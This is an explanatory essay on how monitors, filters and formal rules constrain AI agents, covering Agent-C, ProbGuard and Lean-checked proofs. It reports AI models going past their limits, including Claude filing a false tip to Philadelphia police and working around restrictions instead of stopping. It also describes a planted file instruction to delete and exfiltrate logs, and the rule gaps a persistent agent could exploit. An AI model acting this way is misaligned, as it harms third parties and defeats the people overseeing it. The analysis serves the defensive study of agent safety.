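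The same filter was then applied to a scripted agent and six configurations of the Qwen2.5 language model, for 150 episodes each. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete production logs and send them out. Without the filter, between zero and 84.7 per cent of episodes ended in harm, depending on the agent. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes did. The largest model completed 55.3 per cent of its tasks with or without the filter. A medium-sized model improved from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent with the filter, because when a premature step was blocked, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

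### What an open environment takes away

Baheri and Wei's guarantee depends on the yes-or-no facts capturing everything that affects what happens next. If the facts for a refund agent omit whether a colleague has already refunded the customer by phone, the same tool call could be correct in one case and a double payment in another. When Baheri and Wei deleted the fact about confirmation, a statistical test on the logs detected that something was missing. But passing the test doesn't prove that a list is complete, and there is no agreed list to start from for an agent that reads free text.

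The analyst must also know what each action can lead to. ReGuard learned this from a simulator that reported every crash, and Pandya and colleagues list the need for a reliable simulator as a main limitation. A simulated shop would have to include customers, couriers and banks. OpenAI's pre-release forecasts of misbehaviour were least accurate where the simulated software differed from the real software, and a value function trained in such a simulator would have the same errors. Stopping may also be unsafe, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave both copies unusable.

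Someone must also specify the failure set in advance, and most filters need retraining when it changes. Tabbara and colleagues trained a robot's filter to accept the failure set as a sentence, such as an instruction not to disturb a certain object, but the filter generalized only partly to constraints it had not seen in training. Social failures are even harder to define. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, used a second model to supervise conversational agents used for autism therapy at home and for calming pupils at school. They offer no absolute guarantee, because the state of a conversation is uncertain and social norms are hard to turn into checks. In their view, guardrails tend to be either broad but weakly enforced or narrow but strongly enforced.

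The number of possible actions is another obstacle. The driving agent had three, while Llama 3, with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, can produce about 10¹⁰² different 20-token messages. Nobody can check them all, but an analyst can check the tools that the messages have to go through. Removing tools one by one may achieve little, since *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) found that half of the types of effect it examined were still available through a general command line after the dedicated tools were removed.

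Narrow tools make the reachable set small. Suppose a shop's payment tool can pay only the account on the order, only up to the price, and only once per order. The tool can't pay out more than customers originally paid, whatever a refund agent writes and however capable it is. The agent could still refund every order in the shop, so this limit may be too loose to be much use by itself. A tighter limit would have to depend on whether each refund is due under the shop's written rules.

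## A customer-service agent held to written rules at run time

A shop can turn its written rules into such a limit by running a program that checks every tool call before it takes effect. If the program lets through only the calls that obey the rules, the agent can't break them. As with the filter on the car's brakes, this prediction doesn't depend on the agent's goal or skill.

However, the prediction is only as useful as the rules. A program can't enforce every kind of requirement while an agent is running, and a rule it can enforce may not cover the harm the shop wanted to prevent.

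### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limits of a monitor that sees each step a program is about to take and can only allow the step or stop the program. Firewalls and most of the protection in operating systems work like this. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. Whether a run obeys the rule depends on that run alone.
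2. Nothing that happens later in the run can mend a breach.
3. Every breach shows after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens.

One of Schneider's examples of a safety property is that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor stops the program when it next tries to send a message.

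A monitor cannot enforce the requirement that a customer who pays must receive the service just by blocking actions. After the seller takes the money, the monitor can block everything except providing the service, but the seller can then do nothing. However long the seller waits, it has not permanently broken the requirement, because it could still provide the service.

The same distinctions apply to a refund agent:

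| Requirement | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping the agent? |
|---|---|
| Never read an order before identifying the customer | Yes, because a breach would happen at a particular call |
| Send a receipt after every payment | No, because a missing receipt could still come later |
| Keep no customer waiting for more than ten steps | Yes, because a stopped agent never takes the eleventh step |
| Keep no customer waiting for more than a minute | No, because the clock runs on after the agent stops |
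| Let no reply depend on another customer's data | No, because one run doesn't show what the agent would have written if the data had been different |

Only safety properties can be enforced, and some of them, such as the one-minute limit, cannot. The last requirement fails the first condition because checking it requires comparing several runs.

A shop can often replace an unenforceable requirement with a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce. For example, if the agent never reads another customer's order, its replies can't depend on what is in that order. But the stricter rule also blocks some harmless runs. At the extreme, a monitor could prevent anything bad from happening by blocking every action. Several monitors can run together and enforce all their rules at once, so the shop can add a rule without rechecking the old ones.

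A monitor can enforce more if it may also add actions or hold them back. It could send the receipt itself, or delay each payment until the agent has written the receipt and then release both. Warning the agent and letting it choose another action isn't enough, because the agent may still do nothing. The monitor also has to be able to bring about the result the rule requires, so it can enforce sending a receipt but not a courier finding a lost parcel.

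Stopping may itself be dangerous, as it would be for an aircraft in flight. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, addresses this problem. A complex, high-performing controller normally runs the machine while a simple, verified one stands by. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. The safety argument depends only on the switch and the simple controller, so it holds however many errors the complex controller contains. ReGuard has the same structure but uses a learned value function instead of a verified switch. For a customer-service agent, the simple controller is usually a person who takes over the conversation.

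### From an English rule to a logical formula

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present Agent-C, a monitor that blocks forbidden tool calls and has the language model try again. They tested it on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop and an airline. Under the shop's policy, the agent must identify the customer, by email address or by name and zip code, before doing anything else.

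A person first has to turn this policy into a specification precise enough for a program to check. Agent-C's rule language can require that one call comes before or after another, that every call to a given tool meets a condition, or that a certain call happens at least once. The rule for reading an order requires an earlier, successful customer lookup that returned the customer number of the order's owner.

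The conversation may not reveal who owns the order, so the tools' developers supply *state checks*, small functions that read a fact from the shop's database without changing anything. Agent-C runs these itself, so it doesn't have to rely on what the agent or the customer claims.

Agent-C keeps a trace, a list of all the tool calls so far with their inputs, their results and the relevant state checks. It translates the rule into a logical formula about the trace:

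for every t: if call t reads order o, then there is a t′ < t such that call t′ looked up a customer, succeeded, and returned the owner of o

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Z3 checks whether the run could continue in at least one way that satisfies every rule, not whether the agent will obey the rules for the rest of the run, which no trace could show. Agent-C allows the call only if Z3 finds that such a continuation exists, so it also refuses the call if Z3 can't decide within its two-minute limit.

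This resembles the definition of a safe set, which also requires at least one acceptable course of action. But the solver considers every logically possible continuation, including ones that depend on a tool or a customer cooperating, which might not happen.

The solver treats a rule about later calls differently. Suppose an agent that opens a file must close it afterwards. The solver lets the agent open the file, because a closing call could still follow. If the agent tries to finish without closing the file, Agent-C marks the run as having ended in error, but it can't make the agent close the file. The proof that runs obey the specification covers only runs without this mark, as one would expect from Schneider's result.

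### An order for two kettles

In one of the shop tasks, a simulated customer named Aarav Anderson wants to exchange two glass kettles. Kamath and colleagues describe how Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, handled this task under Agent-C:

1. The model's first proposed call is to read the order.
2. Agent-C adds this call to the trace, which is otherwise empty. The rule requires an earlier lookup, and no future call can come earlier than this one. The solver therefore finds no acceptable continuation, and Agent-C blocks the call.
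3. In the next round, the model works out that it should identify the customer, and proposes to look him up by name and zip code. The rules allow this, so the tool runs and returns a customer number.
4. The trace now contains a successful lookup. The customer number matches the owner of the order, so the model can read the order and complete the exchange.

Agent-C intervenes only at the call that would break a rule. Unlike monitors based on Markov chains, it doesn't estimate beforehand how likely the run is to reach such a call.

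How the model tries again depends on how much access Agent-C has to it. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can read the probability of each possible next token, so it deletes the rejected call, or just one faulty argument, and has the model continue from that point. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all the probabilities, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. When Kamath and colleagues used both methods with Qwen3-8B, conformance was 100 per cent either way. But with repeated prompting, the model completed 36.5 per cent of the shop tasks instead of 42.1 per cent, and discarded about 14 times as many tokens. If the model can't produce an acceptable call within a fixed number of attempts, it receives an error message.

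### 199 customers, 34 of them dishonest

The tests included 115 ordinary shop tasks and 50 ordinary airline tasks, with another language model playing the customer. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks for each business, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling someone else's booking. They ran each task three times.

Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the rules in 77.4 per cent of the 199 tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 83.7 per cent. With honest customers, each model obeyed the rules in about 86 per cent of tasks, but on the adversarial tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 35 per cent and GPT-5 in 75 per cent. The overall averages therefore depend on the mix of customers, as KataGo's win rate depends on its mix of opponents. With Agent-C, both models obeyed the rules in every task, so the figure stays at 100 per cent for any mix of customers.

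The next table shows the ordinary tasks. Conformance with Agent-C was 100 per cent in every row.

| Model | Business | Conformance without Agent-C | Tasks completed without Agent-C | Tasks completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

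A task counts as completed only if the agent also obeyed the rules, which gives Agent-C an advantage in the last two columns, but its gains there are still small. On the airline tasks, Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's conformance by 30 percentage points but its completion rate by only 1.5, and the agent still failed more than half of the tasks. Conformance is thus a poor guide to usefulness, and an agent that immediately transferred every customer to a person could also score 100 per cent for conformance.

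Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with two earlier safeguards, using three open-weight Qwen3 models. DynaGuard is a language model that reads the policy in English and judges what the agent proposes. AgentSpec uses formal rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response, but the rules can't refer to facts in the shop's database.

| Safeguard | Average conformance, three models | Shop tasks completed, Qwen3-32B |
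|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 82.3% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

DynaGuard made both kinds of mistake in the kettle task. It let the agent read the order and disclose details before identifying the customer, then rejected many other calls. AgentSpec's weakness showed in a different task. A customer identified herself correctly, then asked to return a laptop from another person's order, saying that account was hers too. With AgentSpec, the agent tried to read the order because a lookup had taken place. Agent-C's state check showed that the order belonged to someone else, and the agent eventually passed the case to a person.

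The comparison somewhat favours Agent-C, since its developers also wrote the rules for AgentSpec. AgentSpec did slightly better on one measure, as Qwen3-32B completed 38.7 per cent of the airline tasks under AgentSpec and 35.8 per cent under Agent-C. Agent-C also slowed Qwen3-32B from an average of 333 seconds per ordinary task without a guard to 480 seconds.

### What the 100 per cent covers

Each model was run 597 times with Agent-C. Even if these runs were independent, finding no violations in them would support only an upper limit of about 0.5 per cent on the violation rate. The stronger claim, that Agent-C never passes on a call that breaks the specification, rests on a proof. The tests are mainly evidence that the code works as the proof assumes.

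Kamath and colleagues also report that no run with Agent-C caused harm. They count a run as harmful only if the agent broke the policy and achieved the customer's forbidden aim, so full conformance guarantees zero harm by this measure. The result doesn't show whether the agent caused harm that the rules permit.

The identification rule permits some harm because someone other than the customer can supply the right details. Anyone who knows Aarav Anderson's name and zip code can pass as him, and the agent will then read out his order without breaking any rule.

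The rule about refunds has a similar gap. Under the shop's policy, a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal version checks whether the payment method matches the original or has "gift_card" in its name. It doesn't check that the gift card belongs to the customer, so unless the payment tool does, a refund could go to someone else's card.

Another rule requires the customer's approval before the agent changes an order. The solver can't interpret a conversation, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records the approval in the trace. The agent calls this tool itself, so if it misunderstands the customer or records an approval the customer never gave, the trace still satisfies the rule.

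Harm can also result from a series of permitted steps. Suppose refunds above $100 need a manager's approval, and an agent pays $300 in three instalments of $100, each within the limit. A state check that returned the total already refunded on the order would prevent this, but somebody has to anticipate the problem first. The trace also starts empty in each conversation, so a rule about the order of calls can't detect a pattern spread over several conversations.

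Agent-C also doesn't check the text of the agent's replies. An agent could promise a refund that the shop doesn't owe, or give a customer false information about a product, without making a tool call. Outside changes to the data can also be a problem, because Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes it while the agent is working. An employee who issued a refund by phone during that time would break this assumption.

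The guarantee still has some value despite these gaps. An attacker who could previously obtain any order by asking for it now needs the owner's details, and the shop knows this will hold in every conversation. But the shop can't conclude that harm will be rare just because the agent always follows the rules.

### Rules written by a language model

Writing formal rules takes expertise, so Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the shop's specification from the policy document, a list of tools, the available state checks and a worked example. With these rules, Qwen3-8B reached 100 per cent conformance on the ordinary shop tasks and completed 42.1 per cent of them, the same figures as with rules written by people. The researchers conclude that language models can make this kind of guarantee available to non-experts.

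The test can't show that the model's rules are as strict as the human ones, because honest customers rarely ask for what a missing rule would forbid. Kamath and colleagues print both versions of the rule for reading a customer's personal details, and consider both correct. The human version requires the customer number in the request to match the one the earlier lookup returned. The corresponding clause in the model's version accepts any number. By itself, that clause would let someone who had identified themselves read another customer's details.

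The model's version is also much longer because it adds six requirements, joined with "or", each of the form "before calling this tool, look up the customer's details". A run automatically satisfies a tool's requirement if it never calls that tool, so the combined condition fails only if the agent calls all six tools without the lookup. Hardly any run would do that, but a quick reader could easily mistake the condition for a strict rule.

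To check whether a formal rule captures an informal requirement, Schneider suggested deriving consequences from the rule or trying it on particular scenarios. A single scenario, in which an identified customer asks for someone else's details, would have raised the question here. Reviewing rules is far less work than reviewing runs, since the same rules apply to every conversation. But if a language model both writes the rules and works under them, the reviewer is the only independent check on what the rules permit.

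### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Written rules prevent harm less reliably when an agent can use the open web. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic considers the effects minimal.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers the best-known case. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in a form indicating that it might have information. The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them in October. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam.

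According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's written instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that enforced the first four prohibitions perfectly could still have let the tip through. The fifth might have covered it, but a program can't enforce that rule until someone defines "destructive".

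A ban on submitting forms would have prevented the tip, but it would have blocked many harmless searches too, because a search box is often a form. The monitor would also need a reliable way to recognise a submission. Schneider makes the same point about the rule against sending messages after reading a file. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule works only if its author has found them all. The developers of a shop's tools know what each tool does and can supply state checks for it. On a random website, the owner decides what a click does, and nobody supplies such checks.

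Most of the other actions in the report had a different cause. Anthropic, quoted in Fortune, uses the term "persistence" for cases in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Many restrictions on agents are only instructions, which a model may fail to follow. In τ-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to the wrong account when a customer insisted, even though the refund policy was in its prompt.

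Even when a monitor enforces the rules, a persistent model may find a gap in them. Agent-C benefits from persistence, because a model that gave up after the first refusal would never have exchanged the kettles. But each refusal also leads the model to look for another call that the rules allow. Repeated attempts make it more likely to find any gap, and a more capable model will probably need fewer attempts. If the agent used the gap, its conformance would stay at 100 per cent while the harm increased.

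Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. In the meantime, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny, this will last until Anthropic has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. Without live access, a model under evaluation can't send the police a false tip, even if nobody has thought to forbid it, but evaluators also can't see how it behaves on the live web.

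## A household agent warned before it breaks a rule

Blocking a forbidden tool call at the last moment works when the call itself does the harm, but some accidents develop later. Suppose a household robot is cooking when someone calls it away, and it leaves the stove on. Turning on the stove and going when called were both part of its job. If a fire then starts, the robot is already in another room, and a monitor has no action left to block. A rule against leaving the kitchen while the stove is on would prevent this, but it would also forbid harmless trips to the front door.

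*Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) presents a monitor that acts earlier. The method, now called ProbGuard, estimates the chance that the agent will end up in a hazard from its present situation, and intervenes if that chance is too high. Its forecasts depend on what that particular agent will probably do, whereas the filter on the car's brakes only had to check whether some course of action would still avoid a crash.

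### From recorded runs to a chance of fire

The method has four steps:

1. Record many runs of the agent on a task, under varied starting conditions.
2. Have experts choose predicates, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is away". The state at each moment is the list of answers. The experts also say which states and which moves between them are possible.
3. Count how often each state followed each other state, and convert the counts to probabilities. This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one.
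4. Calculate the chance of staying safe from each state. While the agent runs, look up its current state and intervene if the chance is below a threshold.

The monitor can stop the agent, refer the decision to a person, or re-prompt the language model with an explanation of the risk so that it can change its decision.

Suppose the stove is on and the agent is away. At each step, the agent returns and turns the stove off with probability 0.7, stays away with probability 0.2, or causes a fire with probability 0.1. Let f be the chance that this ends in a fire. Staying away leads back to the same state, so

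f = 0.1 + 0.2f, which gives f = 0.1/0.8 = 12.5 per cent.

The chance of staying safe is 87.5 per cent, so a monitor with a threshold of 90 per cent intervenes while the stove is merely unattended. Looking only one step ahead would have given a 90 per cent chance, which just meets the threshold.

Wang and Sun describe a chain learned from real runs, in which the hazard is a microwave running with a fork inside. The risk is 4 per cent at the start and 34 per cent once the fork is in the microwave. With a limit of 5 per cent, the monitor intervenes two steps before the hazard. Blocking the command to switch on the microwave would also have prevented the hazard, so the stove example is the better argument for forecasting.

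### What 30 runs can support

ProbGuard comes with a guarantee that if the recordings contain enough moves out of every state, the calculated risk is very probably within a chosen margin of the true risk. In one of Wang and Sun's examples, which uses a ten-state chain, a margin of 5 percentage points and 99 per cent confidence, one state needs about 1,087 recorded moves.

Small errors matter more when the agent tends to stay in one state. In the stove example, moving 0.01 of probability from "returns" to "fire" raises the risk by 1.25 percentage points. If the agent stayed away with probability 0.9 at each step, the same error would raise it by 10 percentage points. The revised proof therefore requires more data for chains in which errors build up like this.

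The guarantee assumes that the agent behaves like a Markov chain on the chosen states and that the experts have correctly listed the possible moves. It also assumes that the recorded runs are independent and resemble later runs, so distribution shift undermines this guarantee as it would a conformal one.

In the household tests, Wang and Sun recorded 30 runs per task with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which they acknowledge is fewer than the guarantee requires. Even 30 runs without a hazard are consistent with a true hazard rate of up to about 10 per cent.

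With so few runs, some possible moves never occur. ProbGuard adds a small constant to the count of every possible move so that none gets a probability of zero. Suppose the agent was away with the stove on at 30 recorded steps. It returned at the next step 24 times, stayed away six times and never caused a fire. Adding 1 to each count makes them 25, 7 and 1. The chance of a fire at the next step is then 1/33, or 3.0 per cent, and the chance that the absence eventually ends in a fire is 1/26, or 3.8 per cent. Adding 0.1 instead lowers these chances to 0.3 and 0.4 per cent. The forecast for an unrecorded hazard therefore depends mostly on the constant.

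### Fewer hazards and fewer finished tasks

Wang and Sun tested the monitor on simulated household tasks that could lead to a hazard. They compared it with AgentSpec, the rule enforcer from the customer-service tests. A task counts as completed if the agent reached the goal, even if it caused a hazard on the way. The table's last column, calculated from the other two, gives the possible range for runs that reached the goal without a hazard.

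| Safeguard | Runs with a hazard | Tasks completed | Completed without a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | 19–59% |
| AgentSpec | 19.79% | 59.38% | 40–59% |
| Re-prompt if risk exceeds 10% | 14.07% | 47.74% | 34–48% |
| Halt if risk exceeds 10% | 2.60% | 10.42% | 8–10% |
| Halt if risk exceeds 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% | 20–41% |
| Halt if risk exceeds 70% | 29.17% | 48.96% | 20–49% |

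Re-prompting reduced hazards by 65.37 per cent and kept 80.4 per cent of the original completions. Halting at the same limit reduced hazards by 93.60 per cent but kept only about 18 per cent of the completions. At least 19 per cent of runs were both safe and successful without a monitor, compared with at most 10 per cent with halting, so the monitor must have stopped many runs that would have finished safely.

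AgentSpec cut hazards by half without reducing completions. It did better on both measures than halting at a limit of 50 or 70 per cent. Forecasting was safer than AgentSpec only with a stricter limit, and then fewer tasks got done. Re-prompting prevented about six more hazards per 100 runs than AgentSpec but completed about 12 fewer tasks. That trade is worthwhile if a hazard is more than twice as bad as an unfinished task, which is certainly true of a fire.

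Some of the lost completions are for tasks the agent shouldn't complete, such as heating a fork in the microwave, which is itself the hazard. Wang and Sun don't say how many tasks they used, so it is hard to judge how much of the smaller differences is due to chance.

### Early warnings and false alarms

The second test used simulated driving, with an ordinary driving program in control instead of a language model. When the monitor required only a 30 per cent chance of staying safe, it gave no false alarms and warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. A car needs seconds to brake, so the shortest of these warnings is useless. Raising this threshold to 50 per cent increased the false-alarm rate to 75 per cent, and raising it to 70 per cent increased the rate to 100 per cent. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at the 70 per cent threshold.

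The learned probabilities for one left turn suggest why. With a clear road ahead, the chain put the risk of a collision at 47 per cent when the car was almost stationary and 42 per cent when it was moving. The risk was 57 per cent when an oncoming vehicle had priority. A monitor that requires a 70 per cent chance of safety gives a warning in all three states, so its warnings are early but don't distinguish dangerous moments from ordinary ones. The risks are high partly because the test scenarios came from a search for situations in which the car breaks traffic laws.

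Other monitors face the same trade-off. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network to predict from the steps so far whether an agent's run would fail. It used conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold so that about 10 per cent of successful runs should trigger it. Averaged over different settings, the monitor caught between 56.1 and 93.0 per cent of failures, depending on the benchmark. In one 20-step run, an agent was trying to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. The alarm sounded at step 13, while the agent was repeating repairs and leaving the phone on a 2G network. Training the monitor to look further ahead gave earlier warnings, but it caught fewer failures on some benchmarks.

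When failures are rare, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent means many needless interruptions for each failure caught. If 20 of 1,000 runs would fail, such a monitor catches between 11 and 19 of them and also interrupts 98 runs that would have succeeded.

Predicting task failure also differs from predicting harm. Huang and colleagues checked 265 shop runs that the benchmark counted as successful and found that 21 broke one of five rules for tool use. ProbGuard avoids this problem because its experts define the hazard directly.

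### The same chain with a different agent

The chain describes only the agent whose behaviour was recorded. Suppose the household replaces that agent with a more capable one that takes on longer errands. With the stove on, the new agent returns with probability 0.3 at each step, stays away with probability 0.6 and causes a fire with probability 0.1. The risk of a fire is now 0.1/0.4, or 25 per cent, but the monitor still uses the old figure of 12.5 per cent. If it is set to intervene when the chance of staying safe falls below 80 per cent, it won't intervene, although the true chance is 75 per cent. The monitor may also overestimate the risk and keep interrupting a new agent that is more careful than the old one.

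Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, measured how much of a learned chain carries over between models. They used runs by four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the same three sets of customer-service tasks. On average, a chain learned from one model contained 96 to 99 per cent of the moves the other models made. However, the models made these moves with different probabilities, and ProbGuard's forecasts depend on those probabilities.

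Cho and colleagues also trained predictors of failure on features taken from such chains. A predictor's score is the chance that it ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.877 on the model that supplied the training data and 0.786 on the others, and it fell to about 0.55 for some pairs of models. The four models had broadly similar abilities, so the drop could be larger across a wide capability gap.

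Another problem is that an agent with a longer memory may decide whether to return to the stove based on a note it made ten steps earlier, which the current state doesn't include. The chain also doesn't track elapsed time, so it gives the same forecast whether the agent has been away for one minute or three hours. Wang and Sun list the lack of timing as a limitation.

The predicates can also merge situations that lead to different results, as the yes-or-no facts in Baheri and Wei's filter could. Suppose half of the agent's absences are trips to the front door, which never end in a fire, and half are trips to the shops, which end in one 25 per cent of the time. Both count as "stove on, agent away", so the chain gives both a 12.5 per cent risk of fire. Requiring 90 per cent safety would interrupt every trip to the door, and requiring 80 per cent would allow every trip to the shops.

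A plan the experts didn't foresee may not change any predicate. If a new agent dries tea towels on the hob, the state is still "stove on", and the risk assigned to it was learned from an agent that never did this. Re-prompting might encourage such plans, because the model learns which state caused the alarm. Agent-C's refusals might also encourage them.

Good predicates are hard to find outside household tasks and driving. Cho and colleagues rebuilt ProbGuard for coding and customer-service agents, using each agent's latest action as the state because no expert predicates existed. This version's scores for predicting failure ranged from 0.53 to 0.72 and averaged 0.64, even though they reported the best of 20 settings for each data set. Their own method averaged 0.82. They were testing a competitor on a task it wasn't designed for, but the result suggests that much of ProbGuard's success depends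 on the experts' choice of predicates. Wang and Sun also learn a separate chain for each task or environment, so an agent has no chain for a new kind of request.

### Checking whether the chain still fits

The simplest check is to look for moves that the chain doesn't contain. Cho and colleagues found that this reliably detects runs from a completely different kind of work, but is less reliable for small changes. Their chains rejected 61 to 98 per cent of runs with one step missing, depending on the data set. Forgetting to turn off the stove is an error of this kind. A new plan made up entirely of familiar moves passes the check.

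A second check tests whether the current state is enough to predict the next one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits another chain in which the next state depends on the last two. If this chain predicts the runs better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity, the simple chain doesn't fit. The paper combines this comparison of the two chains with a test of whether runs take as long to succeed as the simple chain predicts. On 15 sets of artificial runs in which history mattered, only the two-chain comparison found the problem, and it did so every time. Both tests accepted the simple chain on all 30 sets in which history didn't matter. Nobody has yet shown that the tests work as well on real agents.

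The order test could reveal the merged trips in the stove example if trips to the shops last longer than the other trips. An agent that has been away for two steps is then more likely to be at the shops, so it is less likely to return on the next step than an agent that has been away for one.

An operator can also compare the chain's probabilities with what a new agent does. The old chain predicts that the agent will return at the next step in about 35 of 50 cases, but the new agent in the example above would return in about 15. Fifty cases are plenty to detect a difference that large, so the operator doesn't have to wait for a fire.

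The probability of a fire is much harder to check. Fires are rare, and a working monitor prevents most of them, so its records can't show how often it was right. To find out, the operator would have to run the new agent without the monitor in a simulated kitchen. The simulation would need to include whatever the new agent does differently, such as drying tea towels on the hob.

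## Machine-checked proofs: trusting a result without following its author

The household monitor's forecasts go out of date when somebody replaces the agent, but the conclusion of a mathematical proof holds no matter who wrote it, as long as every step follows from the ones before.

This matters more now that AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians could not, sometimes in proofs too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code and has no human-readable paper. By the next day, other people had confirmed that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis.

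They could do this because the proof is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. For example, finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right.

Until recently, people had to write such proofs by hand. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines generated in 11 days.

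### A payment that never exceeds the balance

Here is a complete Lean program with a proof about it:

```
def pay (requested balance : Nat) : Nat :=
  min requested balance

theorem never_overdraws (requested balance : Nat) :
    pay requested balance ≤ balance :=
  Nat.min_le_right requested balance
```

The first two lines define a program that pays the requested amount or the whole balance, whichever is smaller. `Nat` means a natural number: 0, 1, 2 and so on. The next two lines state the theorem that the payment never exceeds the balance. The last line is the proof, which cites a theorem from Lean's library. The kernel checks it as follows:

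1. The cited theorem states that min a b ≤ b for all natural numbers a and b.
2. Putting the requested amount for a and the balance for b gives min requested balance ≤ balance.
3. By definition, `pay requested balance` is the same as `min requested balance`.
4. The result of step 2 therefore matches the theorem, and the kernel accepts the proof.

If the last line had cited `Nat.min_le_left`, step 2 would have ended in "≤ requested". That doesn't match the theorem, so the kernel would have rejected the proof. A proof with millions of lines breaks down into small steps like these. If the kernel works correctly, it will reject a wrong proof, even one from an incompetent or dishonest author.

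The theorem is a property envelope because it limits the payment without predicting it. It covers every possible request and balance, whereas a thousand test payments without an overdraft would still be consistent with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent.

### An exotic sphere in four dimensions

In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, and the four-dimensional sphere is the corresponding surface in five-dimensional space. Two spaces are topologically the same if a continuous map with a continuous inverse connects them. They are smoothly the same if some such map and its inverse can also be differentiated any number of times.

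The second condition is stricter. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates it with y = x³. This function is smooth and has a continuous inverse, the cube root, but the cube root has no derivative at zero because its graph is vertical there. The conjecture was that any smooth space that is topologically a four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly one. To disprove it, the model had to find an "exotic" sphere, for which every possible map fails this condition.

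Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) sets out the theorem's formal statement. The conjecture is that any smooth four-dimensional space homotopy equivalent to the sphere, meaning the same in a looser topological sense, is also smoothly the same as the sphere. The theorem is the negation of this. OpenAI adapted the wording from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

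This statement doesn't require M to be compact (roughly, finite in extent with no points missing), although textbook versions of the conjecture usually do. An infinite space might therefore refute the formal version without refuting the real conjecture. The omission is harmless here because the proof constructs a space that is topologically a sphere, and spheres are compact.

The release contained 1,931 Lean files with 327,902 lines of code. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not run the checker when it added the files to its public collection. Anyone with the files can run the checker, so nobody has to rely on OpenAI. GeekRadar cites a public record of a build in which Lean accepted the proof with no steps missing.

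The checked theorem shows that at least one exotic sphere exists. OpenAI also released six papers, about 465 pages in all, which argue that there are infinitely many, but the kernel did not check that argument. The lead paper uses a different method from the Lean proof. Morrison, who helped develop the theory behind the paper's method, notes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that this version has no Lean proof yet and invites others to help write one. A mathematician can therefore use the existence of an exotic sphere without reading the papers, but has to judge their other results in the usual way.

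### Reading the statement

The kernel can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose somebody writes Fermat's Last Theorem like this:

```
theorem fermat (x y z n : Nat) (h : 2 < n) :
    x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

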